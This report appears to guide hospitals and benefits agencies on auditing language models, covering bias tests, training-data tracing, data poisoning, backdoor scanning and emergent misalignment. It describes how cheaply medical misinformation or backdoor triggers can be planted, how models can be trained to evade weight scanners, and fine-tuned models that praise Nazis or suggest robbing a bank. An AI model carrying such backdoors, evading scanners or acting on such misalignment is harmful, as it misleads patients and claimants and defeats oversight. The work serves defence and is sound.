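Young and Matthews ran a more careful test on pain treatment. They gave each patient one of eight combinations of race and sex, either stated directly or implied only by a name, and compared the answers with those for a white man with the same case. Where the software allowed it, both runs used the same random seed to reduce differences due to chance. Their main study covered 17 models, including several that ran on a workstation. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a ten-point scale.

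The results for opioids are less certain. A smaller study of four local models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between patients. But the choice of model and settings made a much larger difference. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one combination and 93% under another. A hospital choosing a model for pain advice should consider this variation first.

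### What each test misses

Ahsan and Wallace found significant racial gaps on Q-Pain, a collection of pain cases on which Young and Matthews found no consistent effect. The two teams tested different models and measured different things. One of the gaps on Q-Pain was 0.17 in the log odds, enough to raise a 95% probability of "yes" to just under 96%. A shift this small almost never changes the answer, so detecting it by counting changed answers would take a very large number of cases. An operator that holds the weights can read these probabilities directly to make the outside test more sensitive, without using the activations.

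Testing a model's outputs also covers only the model as it is now. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3-12B on pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but its activations differed between them. Adding a magnified version of this difference to the middle layers reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

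Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, conclude that testing a model's outputs is not enough. Their injections were up to 40 times as strong as the natural difference, so they reveal little about the decisions the model makes now. Their fine-tuning result matters more to a hospital. Training fewer than 6,000 added numbers in a single layer made the model consistently biased. They did this deliberately, but a hospital that fine-tunes on its own past decisions could introduce a bias by accident, so it should repeat the outside test after every update.

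Internal tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a bias that reaches the answer by a route nobody examined. If a hospital removed every feature labelled as race, its model might still treat patients differently because of their language or address, and only a comparison of its answers would reveal this.

Neither test shows where a model learned an association. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a small clinical model with the hospital notes used to train it. About 66% of the model's significant associations with race and gender contradicted the notes. The paper attributes this to the model itself, but ClinicalBERT had learned from general and biomedical text before training on the notes, which might explain some of the mismatch.

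### When a model should use race or sex

A model that could not use a patient's sex would be dangerous in a hospital, because it might fail to suggest a pregnancy test for a young woman with abdominal pain, or suggest one for a man. Ahsan and Wallace do not try to remove race completely either. They warn that forcing a model to give positive answers at the same rate for every group could make it ignore relevant clinical features associated with race, and so introduce other errors.

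How much weight a model should give a patient's race and sex depends on the task. A teacher who wants realistic practice cases needs the model to reflect how common a disease is in each group. But when the model reads a Black woman's notes for evidence of fibroids, her symptoms and scans should matter far more than how common fibroids are among Black women.

The depression result is harder to judge because doctors diagnose depression more often in women than in men. OLMo's gap of 3.5 points could reflect a real difference in risk or doctors' tendency to miss depression in men. Patching shows that sex can change the model's answer, but clinicians have to decide whether that is appropriate. Pain treatment is a clearer test because every patient in these studies' Q-Pain cases should receive medication, whatever their race.

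### Benefit claims

None of these studies used benefit claims, so their results do not show how a model would treat a claimant. Even the mortgage study is a poor substitute, because its applications consist mostly of figures such as income and credit score, whereas a claim may contain two conflicting accounts of why someone lost a job.

Colorado's unemployment agency could test its own tool by changing the names in a sample of past claims and comparing the questions that the model drafts for each version. It would also run each original claim several times as a baseline. Since the tool does not decide claims, any bias might appear as extra or more suspicious questions for some claimants. Reviewers would need to compare the drafts without knowing which name the model had seen.

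## Tracing behaviour to the training data of a fully open medical model

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's model for the usual dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and the model outputs "15 mg once daily". Patients take the drug once a week for this condition, and taking it daily can kill them. Activation patching might show which layers produce the word "daily", but someone has to search the training data to find out where the model learned the error.

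Until this year, no medical model was open enough for people to trace its behaviour to data from every stage of its training. The Swiss university EPFL and its partners adapted the models in *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) from Llama 2, whose training data Meta has not published. In June 2026 EPFL released MeditronFO, a family of medical models adapted from fully open ones. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues describe how they built it in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026).

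### What an outsider can inspect

The team fine-tuned five fully open models: Apertus with 8 and 70 billion weights, EuroLLM with 9 and 22 billion, and OLMo 2 with 32 billion. It also fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to compare the result with MedGemma, Google's own medical version of Gemma 3.

The medical training data consist of 601,519 examples, or about 150 million tokens. About 36% of the examples come from eight public collections of medical questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wrote the rest:

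- 214,654 exam-style questions, modelled on the public ones
- 145,681 questions based on clinical guidelines
- 24,465 open-ended patient cases, modelled on cases written by experts

For the second group, the team collected 46,469 guidelines from 16 institutions. Software gave gpt-oss one guideline at a time and asked for ten multiple-choice questions based strictly on it. At that rate, 145,681 questions would need only about 15,000 guidelines, and the paper's comparison of the questions with their sources covers 16,300. Most of the guidelines may therefore have contributed no questions. Outsiders could check this in the published data.

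Four physicians reviewed the prompts, along with three question-and-answer pairs from each prompt template. The team then excluded some weak sources and stopped treating care as outdated if it is standard in poorer regions. Checking three pairs can expose a bad template but is unlikely to catch occasional errors. If 1% of a template's examples contained a wrong dose, the physicians would have a 97% chance (0.99³) of seeing no wrong doses.

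| Stage | What an outsider can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Apertus, EuroLLM or OLMo | Data, code and weights | – |
| Public medical questions | Every example | – |
| Questions and cases written by gpt-oss | Every example, the prompts and the code | The data that gpt-oss learned from |
| Medical fine-tuning | Code, settings and resulting weights | – |

The hidden part matters because gpt-oss generated 64% of the examples. If one of them contains the incorrect daily methotrexate dose, an auditor can find the example and compare it with the guideline, but can't find out why gpt-oss produced the error.

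### What the medical training changed

IO+'s *EPFL launches the world's first fully open medical LLMs* (2026), which carries EPFL's announcement, reports that the medical training improved Apertus-70B's results on medical exams by 6.6 percentage points. In the paper, this is the rise from 47.2% to 53.8% in an average that combines four exam sets with HealthBench, in which a language model grades open-ended answers against criteria written by physicians. The gain on the exams alone is 6.2 points.

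The guideline questions contributed little to this. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained Apertus-70B without them, the average rose slightly, to 54.3%.

The training also made Apertus-70B worse at following instructions, and its score on a standard test fell from 64.7% to 41.0%. A hospital that asked for a five-line summary might get two pages. Adding some general-purpose examples to the training data brought the score back to 61.9%. The paper describes this fix as largely preserving the medical gains, which is true of the exams but not of open-ended answers. The model's win rate against the original Apertus-70B on clinical questions fell from 79.6% to 57.7%, and its HealthBench score fell almost to the original model's level.

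Clinicians were less involved in judging the models' answers than in preparing the data. In the win-rate comparisons, a language model chose the better of two answers. The team had checked this judge against earlier ratings by 204 people, and it agreed with them somewhat less than they typically agreed with one another. It was especially poor at recognising harm. On a five-point scale for harmlessness, people rated the answers they preferred 0.76 points above the ones they rejected, while the judge's gap was 0.03.

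One of the paper's sample questions comes from a radiologist at Lausanne University Hospital. The judge preferred the MeditronFO version of Gemma to MedGemma partly because its answer described the hospital's scanners and software. The question mentioned neither, so the model may have made them up.

EPFL is preparing clinical trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to examine whether clinicians follow the models' recommendations and how this affects patients.

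### Finding the stage that caused the error

Before searching any data, the hospital can ask the original Apertus-70B about methotrexate. It should ask several times, in different words. If Apertus gives the same daily dose, the error probably comes from the original training on 15 trillion tokens. If only the MeditronFO version gets the dose wrong, the hospital can start its search with the 601,519 medical examples.

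### Matching phrases with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that develops OLMo. It looks for phrases in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain the steps:

1. **Find the longest matches.** From each position in the answer, the software finds the longest phrase that also occurs in the training data. It drops any phrase that is part of a longer match.
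2. **Keep the unusual phrases.** It multiplies together the frequencies of a phrase's tokens in the training data. Long phrases and rare words give a low product. The software keeps the phrases with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. **Retrieve documents.** It collects up to ten documents for each phrase.
4. **Rank them.** Documents that share more of their distinctive words with the question and answer come first.

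The software searches an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find a phrase without reading through the whole corpus, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For OLMo-2-32B, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. An average search takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disks and no graphics cards.

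If a web page contains the whole sentence about methotrexate, OLMoTrace will probably find it. But the model may have assembled the sentence from pieces. "The usual dose of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis is" could match pages that go on to give the correct weekly dose. "15 mg once daily" could match pages about other drugs, and is so common that step 2 might discard it. Step 4 would then put the correct methotrexate pages at the top, because they share the most words with the answer. A hurried auditor might conclude that good sources support the daily dose. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

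The method also misses paraphrases. If the model learned the error from "patients should take their MTX every day", no long phrase will match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this weakness in computer code. After the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did for passages longer than 15 tokens, though it did better on very short ones. OLMoTrace may also split a dose such as "7.5 mg" at the decimal point, because it does not allow a phrase to continue past a full stop.

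An auditor who already suspects the error can search for it, for instance by retrieving every document that contains both "methotrexate" and "daily". OLMoTrace's public version covers only OLMo models, but its core is open source, and a hospital could use it to index EPFL's medical examples, which are only 0.003% as large as OLMo's training data.

### Estimating the effect of removing an example

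Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Liu and colleagues call them a classical approach and credit work by Koh and Liang from 2017. The usual formula is:

change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) × g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

- The **loss** is −log of the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. If removing an example raises the loss, the model becomes less likely to recommend the daily dose.
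- **n** is the number of training examples.
- **g_example** is the example's gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's weights. Each number is the rate at which the example's loss changes as that weight increases.
- **g_answer** is the same kind of list for the wrong answer.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, turns the example's gradient into the shift in the weights that would follow from removing the example. A weight that the other examples hold firmly in place shifts very little.
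- The small **ᵀ** means multiplying g_answer by that shift, number by number, and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. Let g_example = (4, 1) and g_answer = (3, 1), and let H have 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then H⁻¹ g_example = (4/2, 1/0.5) = (2, 2). Multiplying by g_answer gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.008. If the model originally gave the daily dose with 10% probability, removing the example would lower this to 10% × e^−0.008, or about 9.92%.

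The method can detect a paraphrase, because training on two sentences with the same meaning may move the weights in similar directions. It could also detect an example that never mentions methotrexate but teaches the model to write "once daily" after any dose.

The method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so any practical version has to approximate it. The method also needs a gradient for every training example. Liu and colleagues consider this intractable for trillions of tokens, although 601,519 medical examples may be manageable.

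The estimates can also mislead. The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the loss, but large models are rarely trained to that point. It also scores each example separately, so if 20 near-identical examples contain the wrong dose, each may get a low score because the other 19 would still teach the model the error.

Testing such methods is hard because researchers rarely know which training examples caused an answer. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a faster method of the same kind, defines fact tracing as finding the examples that cause a model to produce a fact. But the test it uses counts a method as right when it finds texts that express the fact, whether or not those texts caused the model to produce it.

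The hospital can test the training examples it suspects by removing them and repeating the medical fine-tuning. EPFL's fine-tuning took less than seven hours on 32 graphics cards for Apertus-70B, or 213 card-hours, and 40 card-hours for Apertus-8B. If the daily dose disappears from the model's answers, but remains when the hospital instead removes the same number of random examples, the hospital has good evidence that the suspected examples caused it. Repeating the original training is far beyond the hospital's means.

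### How much false text is enough

The methotrexate error could have come from an honest mistake on a website. Someone could also have planted it, and experiments suggest that doing so would take very little text.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to The Pile, a public dataset often used to train language models. They found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with this misinformation made a model more likely to repeat medical errors.

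The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that the team used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. The team trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens and models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens. It then gave the models openings to complete, such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and checked hundreds of the resulting passages by hand for harmful claims.

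*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. EPFL's reported exam results for MeditronFO would therefore be poor evidence that its data is free of planted misinformation.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that extracts medical claims from a model's answers and looks for them in a database of 416,302 accepted relationships between medical concepts. The review reports that the defence caught 91.9% of harmful passages and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It may be less useful for doses, because a sentence that correctly says methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis but gives the wrong frequency could pass unless the database also contains dosing schedules.

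*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker needs more poisoned text for a larger model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successful attack made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

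The poisoning attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Here is what each result would amount to in a training set of ten trillion tokens:

| | Share of the tokens | Tokens | Documents |
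|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues' share | 0.001% | 100 million | About 167,000 articles |
| Souly and colleagues' number | 0.000004% | 420,000 | 250 |

At the prices Alber and colleagues paid, the 167,000 articles would cost less than $340 to write. Getting the articles into the training data would be harder. Alber and colleagues classify parts of The Pile as vulnerable because anyone can publish there. These parts include ordinary web pages, code repositories and video subtitles. Most of The Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, where journals review articles first, but a significant amount comes from web pages.

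The two experiments may measure different things. Souly and colleagues' trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean data contradicted it, but thousands of pages give the correct schedule for methotrexate and would contradict a false claim about it. An attacker might therefore need more than 250 documents for a common drug and perhaps fewer than 167,000 for a rare one, though neither experiment settles this.

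Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. When they poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, which is relevant to any examples a hospital adds itself.

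### Scanning weights when the data are secret

Without the training data, an operator that worries about a backdoor can examine only the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this purpose. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it does no training:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally surround messages in a chat, and collects what it writes. Backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the examples used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger.
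2. **Pick out fragments.** It looks for suspicious strings that might contain the trigger.
3. **Test each fragment in a prompt.** A trigger has two typical effects. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens most affect the next one, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes far more predictable.
4. **Rank the candidates.** A person can then try the top ones.

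Backdoors often respond to part of a trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one. If the trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", for example, "DEPLO" may be enough.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports Microsoft's tests of the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, including some that Microsoft had poisoned using LoRA. Where the trigger always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models.

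If 1% of the models a hospital might download contain a backdoor of the first kind, a clean scan would lower the probability that a particular model has one to about 0.12%. That reduction is useful, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the test, and Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss other kinds.

The trigger may be a topic or a style rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of the scanner's approach on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner can't test a trigger that doesn't appear in the text the model writes.

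An attacker who knows about a scanner can also train the model to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a different scanner, which reads the weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million weights. In eight models trained to hide the trigger, traces remained in individual parts of the weights, but the scanner's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first.

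Probes might catch a backdoor when it activates, even if nobody has found the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that did this with an AUROC above 0.99 on models with deliberately planted backdoors. But a probe has to be trained to detect the right feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise the language still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers. An operator could use Gaperon to test whether its own scanner finds a known backdoor.

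No backdoor scan would find the methotrexate error, because the model gives the wrong dose to anyone who asks, without needing a trigger. Scanning the weights also does not replace checking the code that comes with a model for malware, which Microsoft treats as a separate problem.

Someone can also plant a false fact by editing a model's weights, without touching the training data, as *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) shows. Even with a fully open model, the hospital should therefore check that its copy of the weights is identical to the developer's.

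### Does publishing the data make a model safer?

In EPFL's announcement, Theimer-Lienhard argues that "we would never trust a clinician whose training can't be verified", and that medical AI should meet the same standard. One objection is that nobody can verify training data on this scale. Reading ten trillion tokens would take one person about 250,000 years, at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, if a token is about three-quarters of a word.

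An auditor doesn't need to read all the training data to trace a known error, though. Once a doctor has reported the daily methotrexate dose, the hospital can search the data for it, remove the suspect examples and test the result. It can also tell other hospitals which examples were at fault. With an open-weight model whose training data are secret, the hospital can only correct the model's answer, perhaps by fine-tuning, and can't check whether the same source led to other errors.

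Published data are much less useful for finding errors that nobody has noticed. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden in OLMo's training data, they would make up one document in every 13 million. An auditor could search for long runs of random tokens, but a fluent article with false claims about a drug looks like an accurate one.

Reading the medical examples is more realistic. All 150 million tokens would take one person less than four years, and a pharmacist who read only the examples about the hospital's most dangerous drugs would need far less time. Three pairs per template is very few, so even a modest effort by outsiders would improve on it. Anyone planning to reuse the examples should check the licence first, because EPFL released them for research use.

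Openness also has drawbacks. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues note that others can copy their method and do less checking. Their fully open models are less accurate than MedGemma, which has 27 billion weights and averages 60.7% on the medical tests. The 70-billion-weight Apertus version of MeditronFO averages 53.8%. A hospital that chose the Apertus version might be able to trace more of its model's mistakes, but the model would probably make more of them.

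Poisoned training data will not be the first concern for many hospitals. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises that, for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in a retrieved document are often a more pressing risk. Auditing the training data does not protect against these instructions.

The MeditronFO version of Gemma 3 is a compromise. It averages 58.6%, and the hospital can inspect all the medical examples EPFL used to train it but none of Google's original training data. If the original Gemma 3 recommended methotrexate once daily, the hospital could establish that the error predated EPFL's training, but it couldn't search Google's data for the source.

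## Checking fine-tuning data for examples that make a model unsafe

A local operator can read every example it adds in fine-tuning, whichever model it downloads. The fine-tuning file is also far smaller than the original training data. Colorado's file had 46,000 examples.

Suppose a benefits agency fine-tunes a model on old decision letters so that it can draft new ones. Four kinds of example could cause trouble:

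- **Wrong examples** contain an error. A letter might deny benefits to a nurse who quit an unsafe ward, although the rules entitle her to them.
- **Biased examples** may each look defensible but together treat some people worse. The agency might have denied parents who quit over childcare more often than people with equally good reasons.
- **Planted examples** come from someone who wants the model to misbehave. An employee could add letters that deny every claim involving one employer.
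- **Harmless-looking examples** contain no error, but training on them weakens the developer's safety training.

Reading the fine-tuning data helps least with examples that look harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary maths, sentiment or code data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that 100 such examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and that filters for toxic text can miss them entirely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. Discharge summaries and decision letters often contain lists, so an operator can't simply delete every example that has one, and has to test whether the fine-tuned model still refuses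 requests that the original refused.

### How bad medical advice changes unrelated answers

Training a model on examples of a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

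*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

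The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, so the wrong advice caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning in general. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. This makes auditing harder, because an auditor is more likely to notice advice never to see a doctor than a plausible paragraph with one false claim.

Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so the test partly overlapped in subject with the training of the copies given wrong health advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) avoids this problem by using 168 questions outside the training subjects. Models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

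In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the fully open OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before this training, but afterwards about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Every Qwen and Llama model they tested, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, also became misaligned.

These files contained only bad advice, which is unlikely in a real archive. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. For insecure code, the threshold was 75%. An archive with a few per cent of wrongful denials is well below both thresholds, although the model could still learn to repeat those denials. An archive of Michigan's automatic fraud findings, most of which were false, would be well above both.

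Language models also wrote the bad advice in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An archive of letters by real caseworkers may therefore be less likely to cause broad misalignment than one would expect from its error rate.

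### The features involved, and how easily the effect reverses

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared each feature's activity on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features that looked most interesting. They then strengthened these in the original model and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned copies. Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters.

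One explanation for why fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model behave badly in other ways is that the model learned to imitate many characters during its original training. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning answers more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, who also behaves badly in other ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open-weight models. Features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and the researchers traced the important features back to web documents about villains and domination.

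An operator could use such a feature as an early warning. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, a level at which the 44 questions revealed no misalignment. But the operator would need a sparse autoencoder for its own model and someone to identify the right feature.

Very little further training seemed to reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

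Dubiński and colleagues show that a model retrained on harmless data can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the earlier bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

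Mixing good and bad examples in one file hid much more of the misalignment. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

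Most archives are mixtures of this kind. A model trained on one might answer general questions well and misbehave only when the prompt looks like a claim.

### Persona vectors as a filter

Anthropic published a method in 2025 that can screen examples before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes it as the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses. A benefits agency worried about callous letters could build one like this:

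1. Ask the model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be callous and once with an instruction to be considerate.
2. Average the activations at one layer over each group of answers.
3. Subtract the considerate average from the callous one and scale the result to length 1. The result is the vector v.

If the difference were (3, 4), its length would be 5 and v would be (0.6, 0.8).

The filter then compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself. Let a(x, y) be the average activations for an answer y to a prompt x, let yᵢ be the training answer in example i, and let yᵢ′ be the model's own. The example's score is

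sᵢ = v · [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)]

and the score for a file of n examples is the average, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. A positive average suggests that training on the file will strengthen the trait. The individual scores show which examples to look at first.

Here are three invented letters. The projection is the product of v with the activations.

| Letter | Activations, training answer | Projection | Activations, model's own answer | Projection | Score |
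|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial that calls the claimant lazy | (4, 2) | 4.0 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | +2.6 |
| Kind explanation of an award | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Denial that quotes a claimant's threats | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (2, 4) | 4.4 | +0.6 |

The average is (2.6 − 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, so this file would push the model towards callousness. A version called a vector filter needs less compute because it skips the model's own answer and uses only the first projection. It would rank the third letter first because of the quoted threats, although the model would have written much the same letter anyway.

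*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the original persona-vector results as strong correlations between these projections and the changes in behaviour after training. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested how well the scores find bad examples. They built four files of medical advice, opinions, computer code and school maths, each half good and half bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each file, removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and had a language model rate how "evil" the answers were.

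Both versions of the filter worked well on medical advice and opinions, where they beat influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example. They did much worse on the maths file, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong solution that treats "half as many" as "twice as many" has the same tone as a correct one.

The vector filter also worked on real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

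A hospital may struggle to build a vector for the trait it cares about most, because the model first has to produce examples of the bad behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that models refused to produce them for 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, mostly those involving failures by clinicians and traits close to general harm. The hospital could try using real examples of poor care instead. According to the study, a full search for the best layer and strength takes about 13 hours per trait on a graphics card, though a quick screen usually predicted whether the search would find a usable vector.

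### Tracing bad behaviour to individual examples

If a fine-tuned model has already misbehaved, the operator can look for the training examples responsible. Xiao and Aranguri searched 378,341 pairs of answers from the preference training of OLMo 2 7B, each with one answer labelled better. The model usually refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Nobody had deliberately trained it to do this. In some of the pairs, the answer labelled better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

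The researchers compared three ways of finding these pairs. The first used 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour to build a direction in the activations, much like a persona vector, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched it. The second used gradients, in a method related to influence functions that needs less compute. The third used a second language model to read both answers and rate how toxic they were. They then removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the training. When no pairs were removed, 7.6% of the answers to the test prompts were harmful.

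| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | Harmful answers, 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Second model reading the pairs | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random choice | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

Xiao and Aranguri emphasise the last column, where the method that needs the least compute did best. But removing random pairs gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, so the difference between 2.9% and 3.6% could easily be chance. The second model did best when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, and an operator with a small file will want to remove as few examples as possible.

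At the same rates, ranking 10,000 letters would cost about 80 cents with the activation method and $13 with the second model, so cost hardly matters for a file of this size. The agency could use both and have a person read any letter that either one flags. If the letters aren't allowed to leave its systems, it would need to run the second model locally.

The pairs came from 20 language models, some of which wrote far more than their share of the bad ones. Removing all pairs from four of the models cut the harmful rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how the four were chosen. An agency that uses several models to write parts of its training examples, as Colorado did, should therefore record which model wrote each part.

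Judging an example by its content is different from estimating its influence on the model. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. A safety classifier called WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999, compared with 0.92 for influence estimates. But the influence estimates were at least as good for choosing which examples to remove to reduce misalignment.

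Influence estimates did better when all the advice was bad. Removing a random 20% of the career advice left the misalignment rate at about 45%, and removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate to 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%, probably because the remaining examples had a stronger average effect.

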